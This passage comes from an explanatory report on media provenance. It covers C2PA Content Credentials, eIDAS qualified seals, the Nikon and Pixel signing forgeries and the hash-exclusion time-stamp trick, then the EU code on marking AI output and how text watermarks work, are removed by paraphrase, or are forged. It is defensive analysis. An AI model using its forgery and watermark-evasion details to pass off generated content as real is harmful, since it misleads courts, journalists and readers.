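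Liability may also change what testers write. A tester that cannot deny issuing a report has a reason to describe narrowly what it tested and to list what it did not check. This would help readers, but a developer paying for the test may prefer a tester willing to seal a broader claim.

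## Content Credentials: whose signatures count, and the Nikon and Pixel failures

Content Credentials is a signing standard for claims that a picture or recording came from an AI system, or that a camera took a picture. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with more than 300 members, writes the standard. According to *C2PA and eIDAS 2.0* (Wagenpfeil, Kolenda and colleagues, 2026), Sony and Leica build it into cameras, Adobe's Photoshop records edits with it, and OpenAI attaches it to many of the images its systems generate.

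C2PA also keeps the list of certificate authorities (CAs) that may certify the signers. For media files, it therefore does much of what supervisory bodies do under eIDAS, but as a private group with its own rules.

### What a manifest contains

C2PA calls the signed record a manifest. According to its technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a manifest has three parts. Assertions are statements about the file, such as which device made it and what edits followed. The claim is a list of the assertions with a hash of each. The claim signature is a digital signature over that list. A camera would make a manifest like this:

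1. It hashes the picture and stores the hash in an assertion called a hard binding.
2. It writes other assertions, for example that it created the picture, along with details of the camera and a small preview.
3. It hashes every assertion and puts the hashes in the claim.
4. It signs the claim with its private key.
5. If it can, it gets an RFC 3161 time stamp for the signature.
6. It stores the manifest inside the picture file.

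If someone changes the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the hard binding. If they change an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they change the claim, the signature check fails.

The manifest is stored inside the file, so if the hash covered the whole file, writing the hash into it would change the hash. The camera therefore leaves the manifest out of the calculation. Suppose the picture data is "LAMP", which the toy hash from the first section turns into 12 + 1 + 13 + 16 = 42. The camera inserts the manifest between "LA" and "MP" and records which stretch of the file the hash skips. The reader's software skips the same stretch and also gets 42. If someone changes the picture to "LAMB", the result is 28 and the check fails.

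C2PA calls the skipped parts of the file exclusions. Its specification makes the signer responsible for ensuring that changes to them cannot alter how other software interprets the file.

When an editing program opens a signed photograph, it checks the existing manifest, records the result, and adds a new manifest with the hash of the edited picture. A reader can compare only the newest hash with the file, because the earlier version of the picture is usually gone. For earlier versions, the reader depends on the check the editing program made at the time.

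In a C2PA manifest, the signer vouches only for assertions that its product created, not for those it gathered, such as text that a person typed in. If a photographer enters her name, the camera's signature shows that the name was in the manifest when the camera signed it, but does not prove that she took the picture.

Checking software can reach three verdicts. A manifest is "well-formed" if its structure is correct, "valid" if the signature and hashes also check out, and "trusted" if the signer's certificate also leads back to an accepted list. Even for a "trusted" manifest, Content Credentials do not establish whether the recorded history is true, according to C2PA's (2025) explanation of the standard. Similarly, Google's messaging app has shown Android users the history attached to a photo, video or sound file since September 2026, but not whether the file is real, according to Sood (2026),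 in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*.

### The trust lists

C2PA keeps two lists, according to *Trust lists*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes the standard. One lists the CAs that may certify products that sign media, and the other lists those that may certify time-stamping authorities. Time stamps matter because, under the specification, a manifest without one stops being valid when its certificate expires.

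If an entry on the signers' list has an end date, software that checks signatures rejects those timestamped after that date but still accepts older ones, much as Chrome did with Netlock's certificates. The software can also use additional lists, and users can store individual certificates they trust.

Another list covers news publishers. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, verifies each publisher's identity, and one of five named CAs issues the certificate. One of the five, D-Trust, also sells qualified services under eIDAS. IPTC's policy, last updated in November 2026, excludes certificates that a software vendor uses to sign for several organisations, because listing one would make all those organisations verified publishers. Expired certificates stay on the list so that readers can still check old content. Revoked certificates may also remain, and IPTC warns software makers not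 to treat their listing as a reason to trust them.

Before C2PA had its official list, it used an interim one, which it describes as a temporary measure for early products. The official list adds a public policy that CAs must meet. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, ending new entries and updates. Certificates already on it can still be used to sign until they expire, and software will always treat signatures made while they were valid as valid under the older rules. C2PA wants software to show which set of rules a file passed. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's guide, Verify, a public website for checking files, still uses the interim list and will switch to the official one at some point.

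### The conformance programme

Products join through a conformance programme that opened in June 2025. It covers products that sign media, products that check signatures, and CAs. Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* sets out how a camera maker, for example, would get in:

1. It signs a legal agreement with C2PA.
2. It describes its product's security, including how the product creates and stores keys and resists misuse.
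3. C2PA's staff review the application and ask questions.
4. C2PA adds the product to a public list.
5. A listed CA issues the signing certificates.

SSL.com is one such CA. Its guide *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* says the company can issue certificates for real use once a product's conformance is established.

Each product also gets an assurance level, which indicates how confident a reader can be that what the product signs reflects its intended behaviour. There are two levels so far, and the CA writes the level into the certificate. An individual phone may get a lower level than the highest its model can reach. According to C2PA's 2025 explanation, the CA considers the product's design and its security at the time of issue. The certificate therefore cannot reflect what happens to the phone afterwards.

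When the programme began, applicants declared their own compliance with the requirements. Scott Perry, who helped design its governance, explained why in a May 2025 talk, summarised in Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). "We don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable," he said of meeting the specification. The plan was to add independent checks and higher levels later. Self-declaration got the programme running quickly, but it means the level in a certificate rests largely on the maker's own account and C2PA's review of it. C2PA also said in 2025 that it had not requested an independent review of the specification, although American government agencies had published assessments.

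### Content Credentials beside eIDAS

C2PA compares its trust list with the EU's trusted lists, and the technical parts are similar. The table shows how the institutions behind them differ.

| Question | Qualified seal under eIDAS | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits issuers? | A national supervisory body | C2PA |
| Who audits? | An accredited outside auditor, at least every 24 months | Applicants vouched for themselves at launch, and C2PA reviewed their evidence |
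| Who can remove an issuer? | The supervisory body, under a legal procedure | C2PA, which manages the list. Software makers can also use other lists |
| What must a court presume? | That the data is intact and its origin correct | Nothing |
| Who is liable? | The provider, whose negligence the law presumes | C2PA disclaims liability for its specification. Contracts and national law settle the rest |
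| Whom does the certificate identify? | An organisation whose identity the provider has checked | Usually a product, such as a camera or an app |

European courts can still consider Content Credentials as evidence, but the party relying on them has to show that they are sound, as with any seal that isn't qualified.

Liability is harder to assign. A newspaper that prints a forged photograph with a valid credential has no agreement with C2PA or the camera maker's CA. If that CA is established in the Union, Article 13 may apply, because issuing seal certificates is a trust service. If the CA isn't qualified, the newspaper would have to prove intent or negligence. The claim would still fail if the CA had certified the right product and the fault lay in the camera.

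### A prototype that joins the two

Wagenpfeil and colleagues published a prototype in July 2026 that combines Content Credentials with eIDAS signatures and seals for evidence in court. The Content Credentials record what happened to a picture, and the signatures and seals establish who acted and in what role. For example, a police investigator could photograph a crime scene with a phone that signs the picture, then add a qualified signature and an attestation that she is a police officer.

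A file's legal signature and its provenance record can disagree. If a colleague opens a signed photograph in a program that doesn't support Content Credentials, the provenance record is broken, even though the legal signature on the original may still be valid. Another file might have an intact history but no legally recognised signer. The prototype is designed to show the two results separately, with a warning and a written explanation, and never averages them into one score. That is sensible, because neither result can make up for a failure in the other.

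The software only adds two checks to an existing system for searching images, video and sound. One is for Content Credentials, and the other is for eIDAS signatures and uses a validation library from the EU. In the published examples, the first check reads the credentials of an Adobe Stock image, and the second produces a report on a PDF contract signed with a German placeholder name, "Dr. Max Mustermann". Neither example shows an image with both kinds of signature.

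Wagenpfeil and colleagues conclude that the combined system works, but they do not report error rates, timings or the number of files tested. They acknowledge that they examined whether the parts fit together correctly and did not run a large trial. They also have not tested the warnings on judges, journalists or forensic experts, so nobody knows whether a judge would understand a file that passes one check and fails the other. The prototype leaves courts to decide how much weight to give such a file.

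They do list weaknesses a working service would have to address. Software with an outdated trusted list might accept a provider that has lost its status, so they recommend that software refuse a signature when it cannot refresh the list. A forger could also cite someone else's picture as the source of a fake, so software needs to check the whole chain of earlier manifests, not only confirm that one exists.

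A company could go further and sign the manifest itself with a qualified seal certificate. C2PA's specification allows validation software to load external trust lists, which could in principle include the EU's. But C2PA uses a different signature format from the European standards, so ordinary software for qualified seals could not validate the signature. As with model weights, a separate seal over the complete file would be easier.

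### Nikon, 2025: a camera signs a picture it did not take

Nikon released a public trial version of Content Credentials for its Z6 III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a photographer, Adam Horshack, had got the camera to sign a photograph it should not have signed.

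Nikon's design depended on every signed image coming from the camera's own sensor, but one of the camera's functions accepted image data from elsewhere. Horshack first got the Nikon to sign a picture taken on another camera that had no certificate, and later an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. That last signature was technically valid because the right camera had made it with the right key.

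Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Later that month it revoked every certificate it had put on cameras since the launch. Nikon also told customers they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of origin, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Photographers with genuine pictures therefore lost their evidence too. Nikon had the same problem as the DigiNotar investigators, because a certificate that could have been used to sign a fake can't show which pictures are real.

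PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that even after the revocation, a camera could go on signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service. The common checking tools also did not look up revocation by default, so they still accepted Horshack's pictures. When he switched the check on, the pictures failed. He asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic, and said that Nikon had done all it could.

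The specification helps explain the tools' behaviour, because it lets software skip the online check of a certificate's status and report this as information, not as a failure. It also recommends that a signing product get its certificate's status from the CA and store it in the manifest, so that software can check an old picture offline. This works when a certificate is revoked for something that happened after the picture was signed. But Nikon's flaw was present from the first day, so a stored status of "good" would have been out of date as soon as Horshack found the flaw.

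The software that checks credentials can also be flawed. TridentStack's *CVE-2026-48437* describes a flaw in how the Content Authenticity Initiative's software validated certificates, which could let an attacker bypass a security feature. Version 0.90.6 of the software library fixes it. Anyone using an older version may get a wrong answer even about a picture from a camera with no flaws.

### Pixel, August 2026: the highest assurance level

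Google's phones were meant to be much better protected. In September 2025, Lynch and Hanna announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the Pixel Camera app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest C2PA had defined. On the new Pixel 10, the app attached credentials to every photograph. The Content Authenticity Initiative, in *Raising the bar for trust*, called the phone the first device to meet the strongest requirements.

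On 25 August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image with a valid signature from the Pixel Camera app. The credentials described it as an unedited photograph. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) also links to a video that YouTube labelled "captured with a camera", although no camera had captured it. Buchanan chose Google's app because of its high rating.

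The design wrongly assumed that Google could detect when someone had taken control of a phone's operating system. Before Google's servers give a phone its signing keys, they check a report from the phone's hardware, a form of remote attestation. The report shows whether the phone started up with the maker's software and which security update it has, but it does not reliably show whether someone has since taken over the running system through a security flaw.

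The key remained safe in a separate chip built to prevent copying. But the chip signs what the phone's system sends it, just as DigiNotar's hardware module signed what the company's servers sent.

Buchanan concludes that Content Credentials on Android are broken and cannot realistically be repaired. He says that software flaws that gave control of fully updated Pixels were already public, and that no software update would remove the hardware weaknesses in phones already sold. The software flaws are fixable, and he acknowledges that an update from Samsung stopped one of his hardware methods on its phones, so "unrepairable" may be too strong for future models. His case is more convincing for phones already in use. Hardware attacks are usually limited by the attacker's need to get hold of the device, but a forger can buy one.

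Google removed the label from Buchanan's video the same day, and he replaced the link with one to another forgery. He had reported the problems at least 90 days before publishing, but Google does not appear to have announced a general fix. Revoking every certificate, as Nikon did, would be much more disruptive for Google because it would invalidate a year of ordinary people's photographs. Nikon's feature had been available for little more than a week, on one camera model.

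The YouTube label also presented the signer's claim as fact. The credential showed only that an app with a certain certificate had described the video as a camera recording. A more careful label would name the signer and let viewers decide how much to trust the claim.

### October 2026: a correct time stamp on a changed picture

In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) published a second demonstration, a picture of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers for the EuroMillions draw of 28 August. A valid time stamp dated the picture to hours before the draw. The time-stamping authority had worked correctly, and nobody had forged the stamp or stolen the authority's key.

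The stamp proved that the signature existed before the draw. Readers would assume that the signature covered the picture, but the picture was in the excluded part of the file, so Buchanan could change the numbers afterwards. In the toy example, if the signer also leaves the last letter of "LAMP" out of the hash, only "LAM" is hashed, giving 26, so "LAMP" and "LAMB" both pass. The specification forbids signers to exclude anything that could change how the file is read, but this rule relies on signers being honest. Checking software treats extra exclusions as information, not as a failure, and the tools Buchanan tried showed nothing unusual.

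Another researcher had warned about large exclusions from the hash in June 2025. Wagenpfeil and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2026 that any attempt to alter a file would break the cryptographic chain, which is true only for the parts of the file that the hash covers.

C2PA could easily make software reject a file whose hash covers nothing. Smaller exclusions are harder to handle, because a program cannot always determine whether a few skipped bytes are harmless. Banning all exclusions would not work either. PNG files, for example, contain checksums that the signer must correct after inserting the manifest, so the hash has to leave them out. Buchanan proposes that the specification list which parts of each file format a signer may exclude, and that software enforce the list. This would move the responsibility from the signer, who may be the forger, to the reader's software.

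The case also shows why the source of a time stamp matters. Google lets the Pixel 10 produce its own time stamps, which is useful when the phone is offline. Buchanan has not tested that system but is sceptical of it. An outside authority is at least independent of a phone whose owner wants to lie about the date.

### What a qualified certificate would have changed

A qualified certificate confirms the signer's identity, and a qualified signature or seal also requires a key kept in a certified device. None of the demonstrations involved a wrong identity or a copied key.

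| What went wrong | Would a qualified certificate have prevented it? | What could have |
|---|---|---|
| Nikon's camera signed outside image data | No. The camera was the real signer | Testing whether the camera would sign a picture it had not taken |
| Tools accepted Nikon's revoked certificates | No, but validation under eIDAS rules includes a revocation check | Checking revocation by default |
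| A Pixel phone signed generated images | No. The key never left its chip | Phones that detect or resist a takeover |
| The lottery picture changed after the time stamp | No. A qualified time stamp would also have been correct | A signature over the whole picture |

An eIDAS audit might not have found Nikon's flaw either, because auditors examine the provider that issues certificates, and the flaw was in the camera that used one. To find it, an auditor would have had to try to get a false signature from the camera.

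The legal presumption for a qualified time stamp covers only the data that was stamped, which in the lottery case was the signature, not the numbers on the ticket. A judge who saw a valid qualified stamp might easily think the presumption also covered the numbers, and the other side would need an expert to explain the difference. A separate qualified seal and time stamp over the complete file would avoid this, because any change to the picture would then invalidate them.

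In the Pixel case, the forger can be the phone's own owner, and the credential identifies only the app. If the owner also had to add a qualified signature, a fake would carry the signer's name. This would not stop the forgery, but it would deter some people and help a victim sue.

It would also remove the anonymity that some photographers need. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights group WITNESS began building tools for trustworthy pictures about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. Someone filming abuses there could not safely sign with a legal name. Newspapers, courts and police forces can use qualified seals more easily because they normally want people to know who is speaking. For everyone else, a credential that identifies only the product may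 be the best available, and its reliability depends on the product's security.

Gregory was writing about Apple, which announced its own system for signing photographs in September 2026. Apple says the system makes it easy to check what the camera's sensor recorded. Buchanan had predicted that Apple's control over both hardware and software would make its phones harder to attack, and that forgers might photograph screens instead. A camera that works perfectly would sign such a photograph and correctly attest to what its sensor recorded.

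Signing is more secure when the claim is that an AI system made the picture. An AI company that generates images on its own servers can keep the signing key there too, so users cannot take over the signing program by compromising a phone. A qualified seal would then give readers the company's verified name, and a company has little reason to label a real photograph as its own output. But the label can be lost. C2PA acknowledges that social media platforms routinely remove credentials when they resize or convert pictures, and someone passing off a generated image as a photograph would remove them on purpose. The EU's code on marking AI content therefore combines signed metadata with watermarks.

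## The EU code on marking AI content: signed metadata and watermarks together

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, now requires companies to mark the text, pictures, sound and video that their AI systems generate for people in the Union. On 10 June 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. The code calls for a signed and time-stamped record in each file, as in Content Credentials, and a hidden signal in the content itself, because many files lose their record.

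### What the law requires, and from when

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reproduces the relevant parts of Article 50. A provider (a company that offers an AI system) must ensure that software can detect the system's output as AI-generated or manipulated. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. A deployer (an organisation that uses such a system in its work) must tell people when it publishes a deepfake, meaning an AI-made picture, recording or video that they could mistake for the real thing. It must also disclose when text on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever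 is higher.

In January 2026, a proposal to postpone the providers' duty to 2 February 2027 was still pending, as the legal news site Mondaq reported. Lawmakers settled on a shorter delay, for existing systems only, in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. New systems have had to comply since Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were already on the market.

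Signing the code is optional, but Article 50 binds companies whether they sign or not. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance throughout the Union, because the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. Other companies must convince the national market surveillance authorities, which enforce these rules, that their own methods are adequate. According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed by 18 November 2026, 103 of them the part for providers. Those 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Amazon, Apple or xAI.

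### What signatories promise

The table shows the main commitments for providers.

| Element | What a signatory does | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Records in the file whether AI generated or manipulated the content, then signs and time-stamps the record | Free-form text, such as a chat answer, which cannot carry metadata |
| Watermark | Hides a signal in the content that people do not notice | Text shorter than 200 tokens |
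| Fingerprint or log | May keep a short description or a copy of each output, to look it up later | Optional |
| Detection | Offers a free way to check for each mark, with a signed copy of the result on request | Companies with under a million monthly users may charge heavy users. Access to text detectors may be limited to experts |
| Interoperability | By 2 February 2027, helps people find the right watermark detector among those of many companies | None, but companies can choose between several methods |

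The code does not specify a technology for the signed record, but IPTC concludes that only C2PA's Content Credentials fit the description. Neither the final code nor the rules for providers in the European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) refer to eIDAS or qualified services. Signatories must protect their private keys, but they may get their certificates from any certificate authority. In practice, whose signatures are accepted will probably depend on C2PA's trust list. A company could also use a qualified seal, but the code gives no credit for it.

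The duty to protect keys has an exception for systems that run on a user's own computer, where the provider may have no safe place to store a key. A signature from such a system is weak evidence, for the same reason as a signature from a phone that its owner has taken over.

### Why the code asks for two marks

The code's drafters concluded that no single technique currently meets all four legal requirements for files that people share online. Signed metadata and watermarks have nearly opposite strengths.

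| | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What a check shows | Who signed the record, and whether the signed data has changed | How likely it is that a particular system produced or altered the content |
| After a screenshot | Gone | Often still detectable |
| Who can check | Anyone with the public key | Usually only someone with the secret key |
| After someone steals the key | The company can revoke the certificate | Published content still carries the old mark |

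Two marks can also expose a forgery that one would miss. If the image generator had watermarked the picture that Buchanan signed with a Pixel phone, a program checking for both marks would have found a camera's signature and a generator's watermark. The code requires detection results to state which kind of mark they are based on, but it has no rule for marks that contradict each other.

### How a text watermark works

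A language model gives every possible next token (roughly, a word) a probability, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Watermarking changes where the randomness comes from. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves seem random, but someone who knows pi can check the record of a game against the digits.

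Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A much simplified version has four steps:

1. The model has written "The weather today was cold and". It gives "grey" and "overcast" a probability of 1/2 each.
2. The program draws two candidates according to these probabilities. It may draw the same word twice.
3. It hashes each candidate together with a secret key and the three words before it, and reduces each result to a 0 or a 1.
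4. It writes the candidate with the 1. If both have the same number, it picks one at random.

A word that nobody chose with the key gets a 1 half the time, by luck. With the key, the odds are better. The program draws two different words half the time, and then at least one of them has a 1 in three cases out of four. When it draws the same word twice, the chance is still one half. The overall probability of a 1 is

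$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.625$

The preceding words vary, so the key leads to "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in another, and readers see no pattern.

A detector with the same key recalculates the numbers and counts the ones. In a text with 400 such choices, the count should average 200 if the text is unmarked, with a standard deviation of 10, and about 250 if it is watermarked. Fewer than one in a million unmarked texts would reach 250 by chance.

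The next table applies this to 400-word texts. Replacing a word spoils its number and those of the next three words, because each word's hash includes the three words before it.

| How the text came about | Words that still carry the signal | Expected ones | Standard deviations above 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| A person wrote it and the model corrected 20 words | 20 | 202.5 | 0.25 |
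| The model wrote half of it | 200 | 225 | 2.5 |
| The model wrote it and a person replaced every twentieth word | 320 | 240 | 4 |
| The model wrote it and a person replaced every fourth word | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| The model wrote it, or translated it from a person's text | 400 | 250 | 5 |

Some passages allow only one next word. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Both candidates would then be the same word, so the key could not affect the choice. Most computer code has the same problem, because a different word would break the program.

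Short texts are a problem for the same reason. With 100 choices, a watermarked text should have about 63 ones, but about six unmarked texts in a thousand would have at least that many. A university that used 63 as its threshold would wrongly flag about 60 of 10,000 essays written without AI. The real method gets more evidence from each word by comparing candidates over many rounds, but it also needs a minimum length. The code puts that minimum at 200 tokens for now, with the expectation that it will fall.

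### Errors, removal and false attribution

Anthropic's explanation gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much better the real system is than the toy one. The code sets no numerical limits either. Signatories must measure their error rates on varied content, and they may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. The measurements Anthropic does cite concern quality. Google DeepMind watermarked some of its Gemini model's answers and found no statistically significant difference in users' ratings.

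Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Free Press Journal notes that independent researchers have removed some watermarks of this kind by heavily paraphrasing the text or having another model rewrite it, and have forged some. Forgery is the more serious problem for anyone using a watermark as evidence, because a forged mark could attribute a text to a company whose model didn't write it. The code requires signatories to test whether someone can copy, remove or alter their marks, but does not require them to publish the results.

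A genuine mark can also mislead. If someone has Claude translate an article by a human journalist, the translation carries the full watermark. Anthropic states that the mark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and that it cannot be used to distinguish a text Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited.

False alarms also add up when people have to try many detectors. Suppose that 100 companies each run a detector that wrongly flags one picture in a thousand, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them flags a real photograph is

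$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$

or nearly one in ten. The interoperability commitment could reduce this. One of the permitted methods is a signpost, a mark that anyone can read and that shows which company's detector to use. Others are a standard way of sending queries to the right detector and a shared detector that several companies run together.

### Finding a lost record

A watermark can also lead back to a signed record that the file has lost. The second draft of the code would have required this for pictures, sound and video. Suppose Example Labs generates a picture:

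1. It signs a record about the picture, gives it the number 5 and keeps a copy in an online repository.
2. It hides the number 5 and its own name in the picture, in a form that anyone can read.
3. A social media site resizes the picture and deletes the metadata.
4. A reader's software finds the 5, fetches the record from the repository and checks its signature.

The number has to survive the resizing, so the company would hide it several times. In binary, 5 is 101, and three copies give 101101101. If the resizing damages one digit and the software reads 101100101, it takes the majority of the three copies at each position and recovers 101.

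The recovered signature can still be checked exactly, but the record can no longer be matched exactly to the picture, because it contains the hash of the original file and the resized picture has a different hash. The reader has to compare the picture with the preview in the record, by eye or with a fingerprint that tolerates small changes. Without that comparison, the reader could be misled by someone who copied the hidden number into an unrelated picture. The draft acknowledged that such a public mark "cannot provide security guarantees".

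The final code dropped the requirement to link the two marks, and a signpost identifies only the company, not the record. Companies may still add the link, which C2PA's specification provides for and calls a soft binding, in contrast to the hard binding by hash.

### How providers have complied

By 3 December 2026, the day after the deadline for existing systems, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several from before August. For six of the older models, Anthropic warns that the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes settings such as the temperature. At a low temperature, a model almost always picks its most likely word, so the watermarking key has little effect on the choice. Anthropic also attaches Content Credentials to the files Claude produces, in formats such as PNG and JPEG.

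Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to Europe. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, notes that users see no label and cannot switch the mark off. Anyone can check a file's credentials for free. The text detector is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses that need it for their own compliance. The code allows this restriction until text detectors become more reliable.

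Other companies have concentrated on images and audio. OpenAI combines C2PA metadata with Google's SynthID watermark, according to the law firm Bristows. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI's watermarks were mainly for images and audio. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as companies that Google works with on transparency tools. If many companies use the same watermark, readers need fewer detectors. Meta has released a research demo that helps people check whether an image came from Meta AI, according to *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026).

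None of this constrains people who run a downloaded model themselves, because they control the program that picks the words and adds the watermark, and can leave the watermark out. The first draft of the code imposed firm duties on companies that supply models, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). The final version turned these duties into recommendations because Article 50 covers AI systems, not the models inside them.

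### A yes-or-no mark on assisted writing

People use AI in writing for anything from checking spelling to producing a complete draft, but a detector usually reports only whether it found a mark. A positive result could therefore hurt a student or an employee who used AI only for minor help. The first draft of the code distinguished AI-generated from AI-assisted content in its rules for deployers, but the second draft removed the distinction, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice*. The final code offers deployers separate icons for generated and modified content, but these are for deepfakes and published text that nobody has reviewed, not for student essays.

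One reply is that Article 50 exempts systems that only assist with editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. Another is that a text watermark weakens as the machine writes less of the text. In the table above, a text with 20 corrected words is practically indistinguishable from an unmarked one. This answers the objection for proofreading, but not for translation. If a Portuguese researcher writes a paper herself and has Claude translate it, the translation gets the same score as a paper Claude invented entirely.

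For files, the mark does not weaken. If Claude only converts a picture from one format to another, the new file can carry a valid signed credential. The credential shows that Claude processed the file, but a hurried reader may think Claude made the picture.

Detectors could reduce the harm by reporting more than a yes or no. The code allows but does not require them to report how much of the content the AI system produced, and which parts. The second draft would have required detectors to report a confidence level for each result, where feasible. The final code dropped that duty, so a text just over the limit can get the same answer as one far above it.

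### Signed records and confidential sources

Signed metadata raises a different worry, because it can help trace a file to a person. WITNESS (2026) objected that the second draft included privacy safeguards for watermarks and logs but not for signed metadata, the most widely applicable measure. It argued that general data protection law was not enough, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in this metadata.

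Suppose an official uses an AI tool to blur a colleague's face in a video, then leaks the video. The file contains a signed record of the tool's name and the exact time of the edit. The record does not name the official, but an investigator who obtained the tool's usage logs could look up who was using it at that moment. Even if the tool handles a million files an hour, it handles only about 278 in any one second.

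The final code partly addresses the objection. It encourages companies to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the signed record, and to put any personal data that is strictly necessary, or that the user adds, in a separate part of the metadata. Otherwise it relies on data protection law, which WITNESS had called insufficient. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its file credentials identify a user. The time stamp remains a problem, but companies could make it less precise. If a company sealed its records in hourly batches and put no other time in them, an investigator would have a million candidates instead of 278.

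The official could also delete the metadata, but signatories must forbid users from intentionally removing it. The code makes exceptions for legitimate purposes, such as security audits and research. It does not list source protection as an example, although it mentions source protection in its rules on logging. A newspaper that strips metadata to protect a source would probably have a good argument that the exception applies, but it should not have to rely on that argument.

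Detectors need safeguards as well, because a journalist may have to upload a confidential document to check it. Signatories may use uploads only for detection and must delete them immediately afterwards.

### Whether a qualified seal on the metadata would help

A qualified seal would change little for regulators, because a market surveillance authority can generate its own test pictures and check them for marks. An unmarked deepfake that is already circulating is harder to deal with, because it carries no record for a seal to protect. The authority has to find out whether the provider failed to mark the picture or someone removed the mark. Slaughter and May considers it unclear who would be liable if a bad actor defeated a robust mark.

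A provider could prepare for that dispute with the code's optional fingerprints. If Example Labs kept a list of each picture's fingerprint and signed record, and sealed the list every hour, it could later match the deepfake to an entry and produce the record. The seal and a qualified time stamp would show that the company had not invented the entry after the complaint. They would not prove that the delivered file carried the marks, but a test of the same system could support that claim. The list would be sensitive, so the company would have to limit how long it kept the entries.

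A qualified seal would help in court if the file's metadata were intact. If a politician found a fake video of himself whose metadata record had a qualified seal from Example Labs, the court would presume that the record came from the company, so he would not have to explain C2PA's trust list to the judge. But a forger would probably delete the record first. If a watermark led back to the record, the presumption would cover the record but not the altered copy, so an expert would still have to connect the two.

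The signed detection result may be a better place for a qualified seal. Under the code, it must include at least a hash of the content, an identifier for the detector and the time. Because the company deletes the upload, the hash is the only link between the result and the file, so the user has to keep an exact copy. With a qualified seal and time stamp, a newspaper could prove years later what Example Labs' detector reported about that file. The result should also give the score, the threshold for a positive result and the expected rate of false alarms for content of that length, so that readers can judge how reliable it is.

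### A watermark detector as an audited service

Watermark detectors need outside supervision more than signature checks do, because the usual text watermark uses the same secret key to make and find the mark. If a company published its key, anyone could forge the mark, so outsiders have to trust whoever runs the detector. That is usually the company whose system is under suspicion, and it may prefer not to find its own mark in a harmful deepfake.

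eIDAS has no category for such a service. The closest is the attestation of attributes, but the regulation gives no method for checking a watermark, just as it gives none for model files. A formal qualified status for detectors would probably need new legislation. Meanwhile, a regulator or a large customer could require an audit by contract or as a condition of accepting the results.

Much of that audit would be simple to automate. To measure false alarms, the auditor needs texts that certainly have no watermark, and newspaper archives from before 2022 would do. If the detector flagged none of 30,000 such texts, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, because at that rate the chance of no false alarm would be

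$0.9999^{30{,}000} \approx 0.05$

The auditor would repeat this for short and long texts, then have the company's system generate new texts, edit them to varying degrees and count how many the detector still found. The code requires less, because signatories may bring in independent experts but can also test their detectors themselves, subject to review by the authorities.

The auditor could also run the detector on a device that holds the key without revealing it, like the devices used for remote signing. An independent operator could then answer queries without being able to copy the key. The code already requires a company that stops offering its detector without replacing it to give the detector to the authorities, who can then still check old content.

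Protecting the key would matter even more for a watermark than for a certificate authority, because a watermark has no certificate to revoke and carries no date. If someone stole the key, Example Labs could switch to a new one for new text, but a detector could not distinguish the company's old texts from the thief's imitations unless someone had time-stamped the old texts before the theft.
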